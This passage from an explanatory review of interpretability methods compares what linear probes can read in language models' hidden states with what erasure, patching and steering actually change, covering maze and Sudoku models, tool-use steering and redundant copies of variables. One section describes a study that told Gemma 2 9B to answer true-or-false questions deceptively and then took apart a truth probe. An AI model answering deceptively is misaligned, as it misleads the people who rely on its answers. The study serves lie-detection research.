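| | Digit repeats in its row | 74.1% | 88.3% |
| | Digit is correct | 71.3% | 82.5% |
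| Maze | Cell is a wall | 100% | 100% |
| | Cell is on the shortest path | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| | Whole path is valid | 84.6% | 95.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Input colour of the cell | 91.5% | 81.4% |
| | Correct output colour | 81.2% | 88.6% |

Local facts from the input were mostly readable from the start, while variables that depend on the solution became easier to read over the rounds. In ARC-AGI-2, the probes read the output colour better than the input colour by the end.

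Some of these increases may come from changes in label frequencies, and Rodrigues and Kang give no baselines to account for them. About 93% of the model's paths are valid in the last round, so a probe that always predicted "valid" would score about 93%, close to the 95.7% in the table. The model fills in roughly 82% of Sudoku cells correctly, so the probe for correct digits may do no better than one that always predicts "correct".

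In Sudoku and mazes, erasing a probe's direction had about as little effect as erasing random directions, but replacing whole states had a very large effect. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced the high-level Sudoku state in the last round with the state from another puzzle, accuracy fell from 78% to 12%. Two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree in about 11% of cells, close to the accuracy that remained, so the model was apparently writing the other puzzle's solution.

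In mazes, replacing the low-level state reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fifth round onwards. Replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last round, when it reduced the share by 26 points. The probe scores don't show this difference, because probes could read the validity of the path from both states.

Erasing and replacing have different effects partly because they change different amounts of the state. Erasing a probe's direction removes one dimension out of 512, whereas a replacement changes all 512 in every cell. Replacing the high-level state in the last round is also bound to change the answer, because the model computes its answer from that state. The model may also recover from small changes, since it receives the puzzle again in every round. Setting the whole low-level Sudoku state to zero in any one of the tested rounds lowered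 accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Rodrigues and Kang also tried a mid-sized intervention with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and describes each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4, so the amount removed mattered more than the choice of features. Rodrigues and Kang did not replace whole states on ARC-AGI-2, so the evidence there is mainly about what probes can read.

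### Taking a truth probe apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to find out which parts of a probe matter to the model's answer. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer "True" or "False" deceptively about factual statements, and examined a probe for truth at layer 20. They ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features by how closely each aligns with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to a small change in the feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

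| Erased | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

Larger sets of features from both rankings changed up to 27% of answers. Despite the paper's title, this model seems to depend on what the probe reads, since erasing the whole direction changed more than a sixth of its answers. Erasing a random direction of similar variance would have been a stricter control for that result than using 16 random features.

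The probe's weights alone did not identify the features responsible for the model's answers. A feature may align closely with the probe but rarely be active, so erasing it removes almost nothing. When Tiwari and colleagues chose features by both alignment and activity, erasing 16 of them changed 17.6% of answers, almost as many as erasing the whole probe direction.

### Weights and patterns

A null result can also mean that the researcher moved the hidden states in the wrong direction. A probe's weights are chosen to predict a variable, and some of them may serve only to cancel noise. Haufe and colleagues made this point about brain recordings in 2014, and distinguished the weights w from the pattern that the variable leaves in the data. That pattern is proportional to Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the recordings or, for a probe, of the hidden states.

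Two coordinates are enough to show the difference. Let z be 1 if Max is cold and −1 if not, and let n be unrelated noise that is 0.1 or −0.1, with all combinations equally likely. The hidden state is

h = (z + n, n)

Only the first coordinate depends on z. But the best linear probe is w = (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate removes the noise and leaves exactly z. The variances of the two coordinates are 1.01 and 0.01, and their covariance is 0.01, so

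Σw = (1.01 − 0.01, 0.01 − 0.01) = (1, 0)

Now suppose the next layer adds the two coordinates, and the model answers "cold" if the sum is positive. The sum is z + 2n, which always has the same sign as z, so the model is always right.

| Intervention | New state | Sum in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | (z + n, n) | z + 2n |
| Add λ times the weights | (z + n + λ, n − λ) | z + 2n |
| Add λ times the pattern | (z + n + λ, n) | z + 2n + λ |
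| Erase the direction of the weights | (z/2 + n, z/2 + n) | z + 2n |

Steering along the weights doesn't change the answer at any strength, and neither does erasing that direction from the state, even though the answer depends entirely on z. The erased state still contains z, and a new probe with weights (1, 1) would get its sign right every time. Steering along the pattern does change the answer. But if the next layer subtracted the second coordinate from the first, steering along the weights would work better than steering along the pattern.

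For a yes-or-no variable and a least-squares probe without a penalty, the pattern is parallel to the difference between the two groups' average states, so it is easy to estimate. An L2 penalty turns the probe's weights towards this pattern, so the probe's direction depends on a setting that may hardly affect its score. Tiwari and colleagues saw this with a logistic regression probe for truth. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% at every penalty strength, but only about four of the 30 highest-weighted features without a penalty were still in the top 30 with the strongest penalty.

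Steering along a probe's weights can be much less effective than steering along the difference between averages. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) describes an attempt to make Llama 3.1 70B use tools less. A linear probe separated the two relevant kinds of state with an AUROC of 1.000, but average tool use was 1.24 when steering along the probe's weights, compared with 0.24 for the difference between averages and 1.68 for a random direction.

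Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, found a similar gap between identifying and steering for facts such as which country a city belongs to. To make the model place Paris in Germany, they subtracted a vector for "part of France" from the hidden states over "Paris" and added one for "part of Germany". They counted the steering as successful if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France. In Llama 3.1 8B, vectors from a linear classifier identified the right category 55% of the time and steered successfully 35% of the time. Vectors derived from how the model's later states respond to small changes in earlier ones identified the right category 75% of the time and steered successfully 56% of the time. Random vectors of the same length steered successfully 0.14% of the time.

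Better directions did not eliminate the gap between reading and steering in every model. Sakata and colleagues could read the correct category of living thing in 90% of cases in Llama 3.2 3B and steer it in 65%. In Qwen3 14B, the figures were 80% and 12%, even though both models had learned the facts in question.

A difference between averages doesn't guarantee an effect either. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) computed one in Gemma 3 4B for whether a gain or loss was settled or still open, which affects how much risk people take. The direction separated new prompts well, but steering along it left the median bet unchanged at every strength, and the average bet rose slightly whichever way they steered. The weights-and-patterns argument can't explain this result. Perhaps the model makes little use of the distinction. When Walsh and Barkett asked it directly whether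 outcomes were settled or open, it was right 52% of the time.

A null result is also more informative if the researcher shows that the intervention had some effect. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), which tried to steer how empathetic a model's replies were, measures how much the text changed overall. If neither the empathy score nor the text changes, the edit may have been too weak.

### Copies that survive

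Erasing or changing a variable can have little effect even when the probe has found the right direction, because the model may store the variable at more than one position. Suppose the model has stored "cold" both at the end of the third sentence and at the question mark. If a researcher erases it only at the question mark, attention in a later layer can retrieve the other copy, and the answer stays the same. This is probably why changing the bridge value late in CODI's latent steps had so little effect.

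Copies of a variable can also survive erasure within a single state, as z did in the two-coordinate example. *Refit the Probe* found that erasing a single direction affected the model's behaviour without removing the target variable. It recommends training a new probe on the erased states. If the new probe can still read the variable, unchanged answers are not evidence that the model ignores it. Amnesic probing includes this check in its repeated erasure, but it may remove hundreds of directions and much unrelated information with them.

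The maze results suggest that the HRM may also store information redundantly. Rodrigues and Kang trained probes five times to detect cells near the goal. Accuracy averaged 85%, but the probes' directions were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.06. Either many directions carry this information, in which case erasing one should have little effect, or the probes mostly predicted the more common label.

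### Steering without a readable answer

Adding a vector can also steer a model to answers that the logit lens rarely finds in its hidden states. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf took the average hidden state at the end of prompts with 15 worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and subtracted the average for prompts without examples. Adding this vector to a prompt without examples often made the model do the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding it at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time. Without the vector, the logit lens ranked the capital among the ten likeliest tokens in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer.

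In ten of 72 combinations of model and task, steering worked even though the logit lens did not recover the answer. In five of these ten, the nonlinear probe did not recover it either, and steering worked 46% to 90% of the time. Only three combinations had a readable answer but no successful steering.

These findings may be compatible, because the vector seems to carry an instruction, such as "name the capital", while the probes tested for the answer itself in runs without the vector, where the model may not have computed it. Three of the five cases also come from the object-colour task, where control scores were so high that a real probe could hardly pass.

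The scoring may also account for part of the gap. At the last layer, the logit lens is the same as the model's output, but Nadaf found the capital with the lens in at most 7.8% of cases even after steering, while the model named it far more often. Nadaf accepted an answer anywhere in the first five tokens but checked only the next token with the lens, so the model may often have written something else first.

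### Simple and reasoning variables in one model

No published study appears to have used the same intervention and matched controls to compare how much the same model uses a simple variable and a reasoning variable. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close. It studies arithmetic on months, days and clock times. Interventions aimed at the input had larger effects in early layers, while those aimed at the answer had larger effects in later layers. This shift occurred at about the same depth in all three tasks. Testing only one layer could therefore make it look as if the model doesn't use the input or the answer, even if it does so at another layer.

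Two other studies address parts of the question. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) transplanted intermediate values in two-step tasks, such as finding a word's opposite and translating it into Spanish. The effects differed clearly depending on whether the intermediate value was readable, so models may work through the intermediate step on some questions and skip it on others. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) compared the effects of swapping a calculated variable, such as the difference between two numbers, and swapping variables closer to the input, to test which description better fits the model's computation.

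The existing results don't show that models use one type of variable more than the other. Interventions worked on some simple variables, such as parts of speech in BERT, and on some reasoning variables, such as the bridge value in CODI and validity in Qwen2.5-32B, but had little effect on others of both types. These experiments used different models, layers and interventions, so their effect sizes can't be compared.

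A researcher could use the eight-version Max puzzle to test whether the state at the final question mark passes on Max's colour or the conclusion. They would patch that state, one layer at a time, from two kinds of donor puzzle. In the first, Max has a different colour but the colour rules are also swapped, so the conclusion is the same. In the second, Max's colour is the same but "cold" and "warm" are swapped, so the conclusion is different. If the patched state passes on Max's colour, only the first donor should change the answer, because the model will apply the original puzzle's rules to the new colour. If it passes on the conclusion, only the second donor should change the answer. If neither does, the model may not be using that state at that layer, or it may have another copy of the information elsewhere.
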